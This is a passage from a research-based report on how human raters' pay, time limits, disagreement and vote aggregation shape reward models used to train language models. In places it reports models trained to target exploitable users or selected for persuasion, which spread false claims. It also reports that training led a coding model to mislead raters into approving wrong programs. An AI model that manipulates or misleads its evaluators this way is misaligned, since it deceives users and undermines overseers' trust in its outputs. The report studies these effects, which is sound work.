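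Larger models, including Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But the results depend on users that the researchers designed to give exploitable feedback. The study shows that a model can learn to target such users if they exist and it can recognise them, but not how common they are or whether a company's other reward signals and checks would prevent this targeting.

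### Selecting answers for persuasion

A user's approval reflects many things besides persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 UK adults stated their opinions before and after the experiment. Most of them discussed an issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers also used GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims the models made. On a sample of messages, its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

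To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. This is the best-of-N selection described earlier, with persuasion as the only goal.

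For the openly available Llama models, this selection increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.89 points more accurate but did not measurably increase persuasion.

The most persuasive conversations contained many facts, or statements that looked like facts. Each extra claim was associated with a further change in opinion of about 0.3 points. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Across all models and conditions, 81% of claims were accurate.

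The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than under the usual instruction to use facts. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive either. False claims were probably a side effect of making more claims, because a model runs out of facts it knows well.

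The total number of errors can still grow quickly. In the conversations the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation compared with 0.9, more than a busy reader is likely to check.

These results show what can happen when developers select for persuasion, which is not what they ask ordinary raters to do. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model predicted only changes in opinion, so its weight on accuracy, a, would be zero in the single-rater model. An ordinary rater comparing two answers to a factual question can reject one because it is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the language models to argue for one side of a political issue, whereas most users ask for help or information. Ordinary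 ratings should therefore lower accuracy less, unless raters notice so few errors that they choose almost entirely by what convinces them. Even selecting for persuasion alone lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only about two points.

The experiments also found a much larger difference, not caused by the researchers, between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers treat the two versions as equal in size, so they attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about that training to establish whether users' approval played a role.

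## How pay, time limits and scoring shape what raters approve

Hired raters, unlike users, are paid to judge answers, but the company paying them usually sees only which answer they picked, not how carefully they checked it. How much checking they do therefore depends partly on what the payment scheme rewards, and several common schemes reward approving answers that merely look right.

### Effort the buyer can't see

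Hiring raters creates what economists call a principal-agent problem, because the developer (the principal) depends on a rater (the agent) whose effort it can't observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this problem for preference comparisons. It assumes that a rater judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The rater sets η by weighing the effort that care takes against the extra pay it brings. Developers can't identify careless raters from the finished language model, because they train it on a mixture of many people's ratings and other data.

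The shortcuts raters actually take are often worse than picking at random. Random picks add noise that mostly averages out over many comparisons, but a rater who saves effort by picking the more confident answer makes the same kind of mistake every time, and a reward model can learn that mistake.

Payment per task rewards shortcuts most directly. If a company pays $5 per comparison, a rater who spends two minutes on each earns $150 an hour, while one who spends 15 minutes checking each earns $20. Hourly pay removes the incentive to hurry, but it pays people for working slowly, so companies usually add a time limit.

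A time limit can keep even a conscientious rater from checking every claim in an answer. Suppose an answer makes eight factual claims, one of which is wrong, and each takes two minutes to check. A rater with six minutes can check three claims and has a 37.5% chance of finding the mistake. With one mistake among 16 claims, the chance falls to about 19%. Tight limits therefore favour answers packed with claims, like those in the most persuasive conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues. Time limits matter less for a specialist who recognises false claims on sight than for someone who has to look them up.

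### A bonus for sounding certain

When researchers know the correct answers, they can pay for accuracy. Wen and colleagues did this when they tested whether training makes a model mislead its raters. For each program, a rater earned $9 for a correct judgement at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. Choosing "unsure" earned $2. A wrong judgement earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at 100%.

Let p be the chance that the judgement the rater leans towards is right. The expected payments are

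certain: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

75% confident: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

| Chance of being right | Unsure | 75% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| 60% | $2.00 | $3.20 | $5.80 |
| 80% | $2.00 | $3.60 | $7.40 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $4.00 | $9.00 |

Claiming certainty pays more on average than claiming 75% confidence whenever p, the chance that the rater's chosen side is right, is above one in six. A rater can always choose the likelier side, so p is never below one half and claiming certainty always pays best, even for a rater who has no idea whether the program works.

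A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people earn most on average by stating their true belief. One such rule deducts money in proportion to the squared error, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the program is correct, 0 if it isn't). For a rater who believes there is a 60% chance that the program is correct, the expected squared error is

reporting 0.6: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

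reporting 1: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.

Exaggerating would cost this rater money.

The scoring rule can also affect how many answers raters approve. Wen and colleagues let raters report their confidence from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and counted anything above 50% as approval. Under the squared-error rule, raters do best by choosing the level nearest to their belief, so they would approve a program only if they thought it had at least about a 62.5% chance of being correct. Under the bonus scheme, any belief above 50% is enough. If clear comments in the code raise a rater's belief from 45% to 55%, the rater's best choice under the bonus scheme moves from fully confident rejection to fully confident approval, while under the squared-error rule it stays at "unsure". The bonus scheme could therefore magnify a small persuasive effect. It couldn't by itself create the difference between the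 two versions of the model, because raters worked under the same scheme for both.

Pay alone didn't determine the raters' answers. After training, the programming model misled them into approving more wrong programs, with the increase mainly at 75% confidence rather than 100%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. If so, they gave up some expected pay to express their doubt.

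Wen and colleagues warn that their scheme is "not a proper scoring rule" and that the stated confidence shouldn't be treated as a true probability. They deliberately discouraged raters from choosing 50%, which gives raters a stronger reason to check. Suppose testing the program raises a rater's chance of being right from 50% to 80%. The bonus scheme would then pay the rater $2.40 more on average, while a squared-error rule with the same range of payments, from $1 to $9, would add only $0.72. In the reading task, where raters earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 otherwise, the same improvement was worth $0.45.

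### Paying raters to agree

Most rating work has no answer key, so companies often compare raters with one another or with a reviewer. Suppose a company pays a $1 bonus for matching another rater. A rater thinks a confident answer has only a 30% chance of being correct, but expects 80% of other raters to accept it.

| Rater's choice | Expected bonus for agreement | Expected bonus if paid for correctness |
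|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer | $0.80 | $0.30 |
| Reject the answer | $0.20 | $0.70 |

When raters are paid for agreeing with each other, a rater can earn more by accepting an answer they believe is wrong if it looks likely to convince the others. If the others reason the same way, the group can approve an answer that few of its members believe. The incentive is particularly bad for experts, because their honest judgement is least likely to match the others' when they notice a mistake that only an expert would catch.

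A rater who could be removed from a project for falling below an agreement target has a reason to predict the reviewer's opinion, even without a bonus. As with screening raters for agreement, this can still improve accuracy if the reviewer has checked the facts.

Careful reviewers can check only so many ratings. In the model by Liu and colleagues, the chance that a rater agrees with an expert is

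1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2),

where p is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A, q is the probability that the expert does, and η is the share of comparisons the rater treats with care. If p and q are both 0.7, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. Telling them apart would take about 240 checked comparisons, if the company accepts a 5% chance of passing the coin-flipper and a 20% chance of failing the careful rater. If p and q are both 0.9, careful raters agree 82% of the time and about 13 comparisons are enough.

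Preferences in real datasets are often close to evenly split. In three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues analysed, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked comparisons per rater. For someone who rates 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly review would cover roughly 10% to 50% of their work. The researchers point out that a company able to afford this could hire the experts as raters instead, but would then need a way to check them.

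Their alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice and see whether they make the same choice. This doesn't penalise unusual tastes and costs less than hiring an expert. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass, because the longer answer is the same one each time.

### Hidden test questions

Companies can also mix in questions whose answers they already know, sometimes called golden questions, and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried this with 90 people on Prolific in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

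Half the raters saw two test comparisons that looked like ordinary ones. The rest saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular answer, which many surveys use to catch people who aren't reading. The percentages below are the raters' accuracy on the other seven questions.

| Type of test | Passed both tests | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
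| Question with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking tests separated better and worse raters by 11.1 percentage points, and the instructions by 7.0. Even the larger gap is less than one question out of seven, so the experiment is only modest evidence that one kind of test is better. It also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because the researchers offered it to everyone.

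"Accuracy" here meant agreement with the dataset's existing labels, on pairs for which a reward model was at least 90% sure of the answer. The researchers had chosen the test questions similarly, but required more than 99.99% certainty. Test questions need clear answers to be fair, so they mostly catch raters who aren't paying attention. A rater can pass every test and still approve a convincing mistake about a drug dose. If the reward model has learned to favour confident writing, some of its most certain choices may also be wrong, and a rater who notices will fail those questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the questions first.

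Two tests are also too few, because someone guessing at random passes both a quarter of the time. The researchers recommend a few tens of tests, or up to a hundred. Raters who learn to recognise the tests can answer those carefully and guess on the rest.

Even tests that raters can't recognise have limits, because raters can adjust their effort. As the number of tests grows, the result depends less on luck, so a rater can do just enough to score slightly above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that when a contract gets raters to work at the level the company wants, their chance of failing by bad luck shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of tests. Going from 25 tests to 100 cuts this chance by a little more than half. If raters didn't adjust their effort, the chance would shrink exponentially.

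Hidden tests don't work for a chatbot's users, who write their own questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose showing users answers from two models of different strength and keeping the ratings of people who pick the stronger model's answer more often. This can filter out random clicks, but if the stronger model is more convincing as well as more accurate, it would also favour users who pick the more convincing answer.

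### Payment without an answer key

Peer prediction methods try to reward honesty by basing people's pay on how their reports compare with one another, without knowing the correct answers. The crudest version pays for simple agreement, and more careful versions remove some of its faults. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) discusses Correlated Agreement, a well-known version by Dasgupta and Ghosh. In its simplest form, this method pays two raters for agreeing about the same answer and deducts the rate at which they agree about unrelated answers.

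With the deduction, raters who approve everything earn nothing, because they agree 100% of the time on both the same answer and unrelated answers. If half of the answers are correct and honest raters each judge them correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, they agree on the same answer 68% of the time and on unrelated answers 50% of the time, so they earn 18 cents for every dollar at stake.

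The method fails if raters can all see the same misleading cue. Suppose half of the answers sound confident, whether or not they are correct, and the raters approve exactly those. Two of these raters will always agree when they rate the same answer, and half the time when they rate unrelated answers, so they earn 50 cents. Raters who checked thoroughly and were right 95% of the time would earn only about 40 cents. Because the payment is based on other people's reports, it rewards agreement whether raters checked the answers or relied on a shared impression, and relying on the impression takes less work.

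Newer methods improve other aspects of the incentives:

- Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a combination of bonuses and penalties for preference comparisons. If everyone follows the same strategy, no stable arrangement pays more than telling the truth.
- Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that earlier methods make honesty best only for the average score. A rater who has to stay above a cutoff cares about the chance of clearing it, which a different strategy might improve. For judgements with two possible values, their method makes honesty the best way to clear any cutoff.
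- Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, address what happens when someone has to reduce a detailed opinion to a ranking. They pay raters according to how well their ranking matches that of one randomly chosen person, and prove that honest ranking is best under several standard models of preference.

These guarantees cover only whether people report their judgements honestly. Someone could honestly report a judgement based on an answer's confident tone, without having checked the facts.

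Raters may also fail to learn that honesty pays. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* proves that raters who adjust their strategy with experience won't necessarily end up telling the truth, even if their learning meets a standard condition for success. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) adds that how well a method encourages honesty is separate from how well its payments measure the quality of people's work. A company that used the payments to decide whom to remove could therefore remove good raters even if everyone was honest.

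### What workers report

The best information about working conditions in 2026 comes from interviews and first-person accounts. 凤凰网's report seems to be a translation of "You Could Be Next", an article by The Verge and New York Magazine. The opening of that article appears in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Almost all the Mercor workers interviewed said that requirements grew as projects continued, while pay and the time allowed for each task fell. One retail expert's time limit fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Managers removed people who couldn't keep up.

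Software called Insightful recorded the working time of a television writer whom the report calls Chris. It could mark time as unproductive, which might reduce his pay, and it asked whether he was working if he didn't type for a few minutes. Such software can count careful reading as idle time. The companies say they need it to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

Chris responded by switching off the timer while he read instructions, and again when he ran over the limit. Workers like him may keep up the quality of their ratings by working for free, so a shorter limit doesn't necessarily reduce checking. But this unpaid work makes the recorded times understate how long the task takes, which could make the limit look reasonable to managers.

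A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria described a project that cut the time allowed for tasks and withheld pay for those that ran over. The workforce tripled at the same time, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. She said team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and colleagues worried about losing the project over a single poorly rated task. In an article excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler wrote that companies hired her for and dismissed her from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor, responding to details from her article, said it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

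These accounts describe the same main pressures, but the people who spoke to journalists aren't a random sample of raters. Many were writing rubrics or difficult questions, not comparing finished answers. Nobody in these reports measured whether accuracy fell when time limits became shorter.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A shorter limit also makes it more tempting to let an AI do the work. The retail expert turned to chatbots for help with her questions after her limit had fallen to three and a half hours, switching off Insightful first. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated, and had it rewrite anything that did. In 凤凰网's report, employees of data companies describe filtering out AI-generated work as a constant battle.

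Researchers also have to guard against raters using chatbots. Wen and colleagues removed raters who submitted ChatGPT-style text, and disabled copying in their programming interface so that raters couldn't paste the code into a chatbot. A rater could still retype a short program or photograph the screen.

The usual checks are poorly suited to catching raters who consult chatbots. A good chatbot will pass hidden tests with obvious answers. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to agree, so payment for agreement rewards them. The company pays for an expert's judgement but trains its reward model partly on a chatbot's preferences, including any preference for polished writing. None of these sources estimates how many ratings come from chatbots.

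### Whether high pay buys care

Higher pay helps attract people with credentials, since few lawyers would do this work for $16 an hour, but it doesn't necessarily make them check carefully. A lawyer who earns $150 an hour whether or not she finds a mistake has no more direct financial reason to look for one than a crowd rater who earns a flat $16 an hour.

Paying extra for accuracy seems to help on simpler work. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), 307 people labelled images for a base payment of £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. The researchers also gave some people clear rules and others vaguer standards. People with both the rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at 86.7%. The rules and the bonus both slowed the work, but the rules improved accuracy at a lower labour cost. The researchers could check image labels against a correct answer,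 which is much harder to do for legal advice. Searches found no experiment that varied pay or time limits and measured how often raters accepted convincing mistakes in a model's answers.

High flat pay can still encourage care if raters expect to lose the job over bad work. Suppose an expert earns $150 an hour on a project with 100 hours of work left, and could earn $50 an hour elsewhere. Losing the project would cost her $10,000. If skipping a half-hour check raises her chance of removal by one percentage point, it costs her $100 on average. She could earn only $75 by spending that half hour on another task, so she does better to check. Under the same conditions, a rater who earns $20 an hour and could earn $18 elsewhere would lose $2 on average by skipping the check and gain $10, so she does better to skip it.

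This incentive depends on the project lasting. With ten hours left, the expert's expected loss falls from $100 to $10, so skipping the check earns more. Projects that end without warning therefore weaken one of the main ways high pay could encourage care. The incentive also depends on why companies remove people. If experts lose projects for being slow, as some workers report, a high hourly rate gives them a stronger reason to hurry.

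## What rater disagreement means and how it is turned into one label

Even careful, well-paid raters often disagree about which answer is better. When developers have several judgements of the same answers, they usually reduce them to one label by majority vote before training a reward model. This works well when the disagreement comes from careless mistakes, but it discards the most accurate judgement when one rater has noticed an error that the others missed.

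### Four reasons raters disagree

Raters sometimes make careless mistakes. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who twice scored an answer that only repeated the user's message, giving it 1 out of 100 one time and 47 the other, probably without reading it properly. Using more raters corrects for such mistakes, as long as they make them on different answers.

Raters also differ in what they know. In the earlier example of the kidney patient with nerve pain, a kidney specialist would reject the answer with the wrong dose, while most other raters might approve it. Adding raters from the same pool doesn't help. If one rater in ten knows the dose, a group of ten has a 65% chance of including someone who does, but that person will usually be outvoted.

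Other raters disagree because they want different things or read the instructions differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer rejected the idea while the other listed methods. Adding raters would give a better estimate of how opinion divides on such a pair, but it wouldn't bring the raters closer to agreement. Clearer instructions can resolve disagreement about what a word means, but not about values.

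Finally, a rater may have no settled preference. One rater in the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked a few months apart, were almost unrelated. Adding more raters would make the average stable, but the individual scores would still mean very little.

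Asking the same person the same question twice separates some of these cases. People who slip or have no settled preference tend to contradict themselves. Someone who doesn't know the right dose or has unusual values will usually repeat their answer, so a consistent answer can still be wrong.

It is hard to say how common each cause is. Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the disagreements they examined at least partly to matters such as length, complexity and unclear requests. They also studied HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which three to five people scored each answer. Raters disagreed substantially on 24% of its comparisons. Factual or other errors contributed to 24% of the disagreements sampled from HelpSteer2 and 14% of those from MultiPref.

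Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to the rater having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed while rating, but both are hard to distinguish from mistakes. For example, one rater scored an accurate explanation of geocaching 89 and then 15. The researchers classified this as a lack of preference, but the rater could just as easily have misread the answer.

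Their estimate of how often raters contradict themselves is probably too high as well. In PRISM, the dataset with the "Hello" example, they report inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had the same answer as well as the same prompt, and giving different answers different scores isn't inconsistent.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who choose between two answers by flipping coins will agree half the time, so an agreement rate means little without a baseline. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

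κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of comparisons on which two raters agree. The baseline, p_e, is how often they would agree if each chose A and B at their usual rates but ignored the answers' content. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 70% of comparisons. If each picks A half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.40. If each picks B 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so kappa is only about 0.06.

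Kappa depends on the share of correct answers as well as on the raters' accuracy, so a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the raters are poor. Suppose two raters decide whether answers are correct, and each is right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree on 74.5% of answers. If half of the answers are correct, their kappa is 0.49. If 95% are correct, it falls to 0.15, although the raters are just as accurate. Kappas from datasets with different shares of correct answers are therefore hard to compare.

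Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. When three of the researchers independently sorted disagreements by cause, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58, so classifying the causes is also partly a matter of judgement.

Raw disagreement rates can also overstate how much raters disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases. But any difference on the five-point scale counted as disagreement, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing ratings at random would disagree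 by this measure 96% of the time.

### What a majority vote removes

Majority voting reduces errors when raters make mistakes independently. If each of five raters is wrong on 30% of answers, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same answer, which happens about 16% of the time.

Now suppose part of the same 30% error rate comes from a shared weakness. On 20% of the answers, all the raters make the same mistake because of a cue such as confident wording. On the rest, each rater errs independently 12.5% of the time, which keeps each rater's total error rate at 30%.

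| Number of raters | Majority wrong, independent mistakes | Majority wrong, shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 23% |
| 5 | 16% | 21% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% |

With the shared cue, adding raters never brings the error rate below 20%. Two raters misled by the same cue give the same verdict 82.5% of the time, compared with 58% for two equally accurate raters who make independent mistakes. A company that chose the pool with higher agreement would therefore choose the one whose shared mistakes can't be removed by voting.

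Even a unanimous vote can be poor evidence. When all five raters agree, they are wrong only 1.4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but about a third of the time if they have the shared weakness. These figures depend on the invented 20%, but the same problem arises whenever a cue misleads most raters at once.

When raters differ in taste, there may be no mistake for a majority vote to remove, and the vote makes a moderate preference look like a strong one. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model trained on individual picks should score A about 0.85 higher, as explained earlier. A majority of five randomly chosen people will pick A 84% of the time, so training on majority labels raises the gap to about 1.6. With 15 people, the gap is about 2.9.

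Majority voting can also repeatedly exclude the views of the same people. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which it under-represented some social groups, and points out that the method of combining labels determines which interpretations a reward model can learn from. Some developers drop disputed comparisons altogether. Nvidia, for example, left items with high disagreement out of its original release of HelpSteer2. This removes many careless ratings, but also cases in which one rater saw a problem that the others missed.

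### Weighting raters by reliability

Some raters are better than others, so it seems sensible to give them more weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for this in 1979. It estimates each rater's reliability without an answer key:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess for each item.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Revise the guesses, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
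4. Repeat the last two steps until the guesses stop changing.

In the full method, the guesses are probabilities, and each rater has a separate rate for each kind of mistake. In the simplest case, with two equally likely labels and independent mistakes, a rater who is right with probability q gets a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)). That weight is about 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and about 0.62 for one who is right 65% of the time, so one 90% rater can outvote three 65% raters, but not four.

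This method works only if the first guesses are mostly right and the raters' mistakes are independent. Suppose four crowd raters have the shared weakness from the table, and a fifth rater is an expert who judges all 100 answers correctly. On the 20 answers with the misleading cue, the four crowd raters outvote the expert. The expert agrees with the majority on only about 79 answers, while each crowd rater agrees with the majority on about 90. The method gives the expert a weight of about 1.3 and each crowd rater about 2.2, even though the crowd raters are right only 70% of the time. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the new weights produce the same wrong labels.

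Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show that such methods can depend entirely on the majority. Their method can also give a rater a negative weight, which reverses that person's choices. They tested it on simulated raters who compared sequences of actions, not text. It learned the right ranking in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who tended to prefer the worse option, but never with one reliable rater and three contrary ones. Reversing every score and every weight fits the ratings equally well, so the method must assume that most raters are reliable. The same circularity applies in the less extreme case of raters who share a weakness on some answers.

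Cai and Li describe a similar ambiguity in their method for filtering users' ratings. Suppose a user prefers one model's answers 60% of the time. The model may be better in 60% of comparisons, with the user paying full attention. Or the model may always be better, with the user paying attention only 20% of the time and guessing otherwise. Both explanations predict the same ratings. To choose between them, Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples.

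Researchers still use reliability estimates to train language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that these estimates improved models of up to eight billion parameters trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It also says that larger models may be less affected by noise but won't eliminate systematic conflicts between raters.

### Removing inconsistent raters

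A company can also check how consistent each rater's own answers are and remove the least consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be for an AI to help with various requests. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests and moved average scores by about 13 points out of 100.

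The detailed results support a weaker claim. The 13-point difference is between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. To test the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request. The majority changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how they get from these counts to 18.6%.

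The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much a random selection of that rater's scores varies, but requests on one theme can differ in severity. Suppose one rater scores five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from mild to serious, while another gives all five 90. If both use the whole scale on other themes, the first rater counts as less consistent. The first rater's average is also lower, so the measure itself could produce some of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

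Better evidence comes from requests that differed only in wording. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average scores for the two versions also differed by about 15 points, so the wording affected the group, not just a few erratic raters.

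These results don't show that the more consistent raters were more accurate. They judged requests more harshly, but there was no independent standard of harm to check their judgments against. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Companies also couldn't easily screen for consistency in advance, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers tested barely predicted it.

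### What role a rater is supposed to play

How a company should treat a rater who disagrees with the others depends on why it asked for ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public.

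Suppose four raters approve the answer with the wrong dose of gabapentin, and a kidney specialist rejects it.

| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | How to treat the specialist's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Designers who disagree can overrule it |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | A reason to believe the dose is wrong, perhaps stronger than the other four ratings |
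| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views | One person's opinion, with no extra weight for medical knowledge |
| Hold authority | A random, representative group | One vote, whether or not the specialist is right |

For a question about medication, Coyne recommends treating ratings as evidence about facts. Designers who use raters to extend their own judgement could reach the same result if they want the correct dose. They should then choose raters who know about medication, rather than raters who resemble the designers. Experts found through a recruiting firm wouldn't have authority in Coyne's sense, because they don't represent the public.

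Whether agreement matters also depends on these roles. If raters are all trying to identify the same fact, disagreement means some of them are wrong. But if they represent a divided public, their disagreement is part of what the company wanted to learn, and removing raters for disagreeing discards that information. Coyne suggests training on the share of raters who chose each answer when the aim is to measure a community's views.

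Coyne considers a single majority label defensible for facts, citing reasoning that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. If raters make independent mistakes and are each right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. When the same cue fools most raters, their mistakes are not independent, so a majority vote is least reliable on convincing mistakes. The specialist's explanation of why the dose is dangerous is better evidence than four approvals from people who didn't check the dose.

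Companies often mix the roles they give raters. Coyne classifies the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT mainly as extending the designers' judgement, and those in Anthropic's 2022 work as providing evidence. But OpenAI also tested how well candidate raters recognised speech that different groups might find sensitive, and Anthropic's researchers discussed difficult cases with raters, which made the raters' judgements less independent. OpenAI told raters to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne thinks this confusion may partly explain why raters agree so little.

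A company could also select only experts who agree with it, then claim to have deferred to experts. The experts would then appear to share responsibility for the model's mistakes, even though the company kept most of the control.

Coyne's main recommendation is to collect separate ratings for separate qualities. Specialists could judge whether a dose is correct, the company could decide whether the model should sound formal or friendly, and a representative group could decide how it should handle political controversies. This would stop four raters who like an answer's tone from outvoting the one who knows the dose. The company would still have to decide how much each quality should count in the final reward.

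### What the trained model learns from a split

An ordinary reward model can't represent disagreement properly, even in theory. It should give two answers equal scores if every rater considers them equally good, but also if half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Developers can't use the scores alone to distinguish these cases.

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, they trained one model to predict the raters' combined scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when the raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when each answer had raters who strongly preferred it, and 0.86 when most raters considered the answers tied.

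Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's made the model less confident in general, but no better at identifying the pairs that raters disagreed on. On the MultiPref comparisons where raters agreed, its average confidence in the answer it ranked higher fell from 79% to 67%.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better at distinguishing pairs of answers that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses models that predict an average score and how much scores vary around it. AI raters can also fail to account for disagreement. In a benchmark scored by an AI rater, Zhang and colleagues found cases where the rater penalised models for asking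 about an unclear request or refusing an unsafe one, even though people disagree about such answers.

Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways: keeping every rating, taking the majority, averaging, using the first rater's score, or keeping only answers on which everyone agreed. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But the 5,475 ratings covered only 1,761 answers, so unless the researchers matched the dataset sizes, keeping every rating also provided about three times as many training examples. Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

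Keeping every label also doesn't make the reward model favor a correct answer that most raters reject. If four raters in five prefer the answer with the wrong dose, a reward model trained on all their picks would still score it higher than the correct one, though the specialist's rating would narrow the gap. Training with a weak penalty β could then make the language model write the wrong answer almost every time.

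A reward model that predicts disagreement could flag this pair, and developers could then have someone check the dose. It would be much less likely to flag a pair where the wrong dose had convinced all five raters, because the raters would have agreed.

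## Ways to help raters judge accuracy

Developers can change how people judge answers, or base the reward on something other than a person's impression. They can ask raters to list errors before rating an answer, have experts write rubrics, show raters model-written critiques, have two models debate, or check answers automatically. Each method makes some mistakes easier to catch, but none catches every persuasive wrong answer.

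### Asking for errors first

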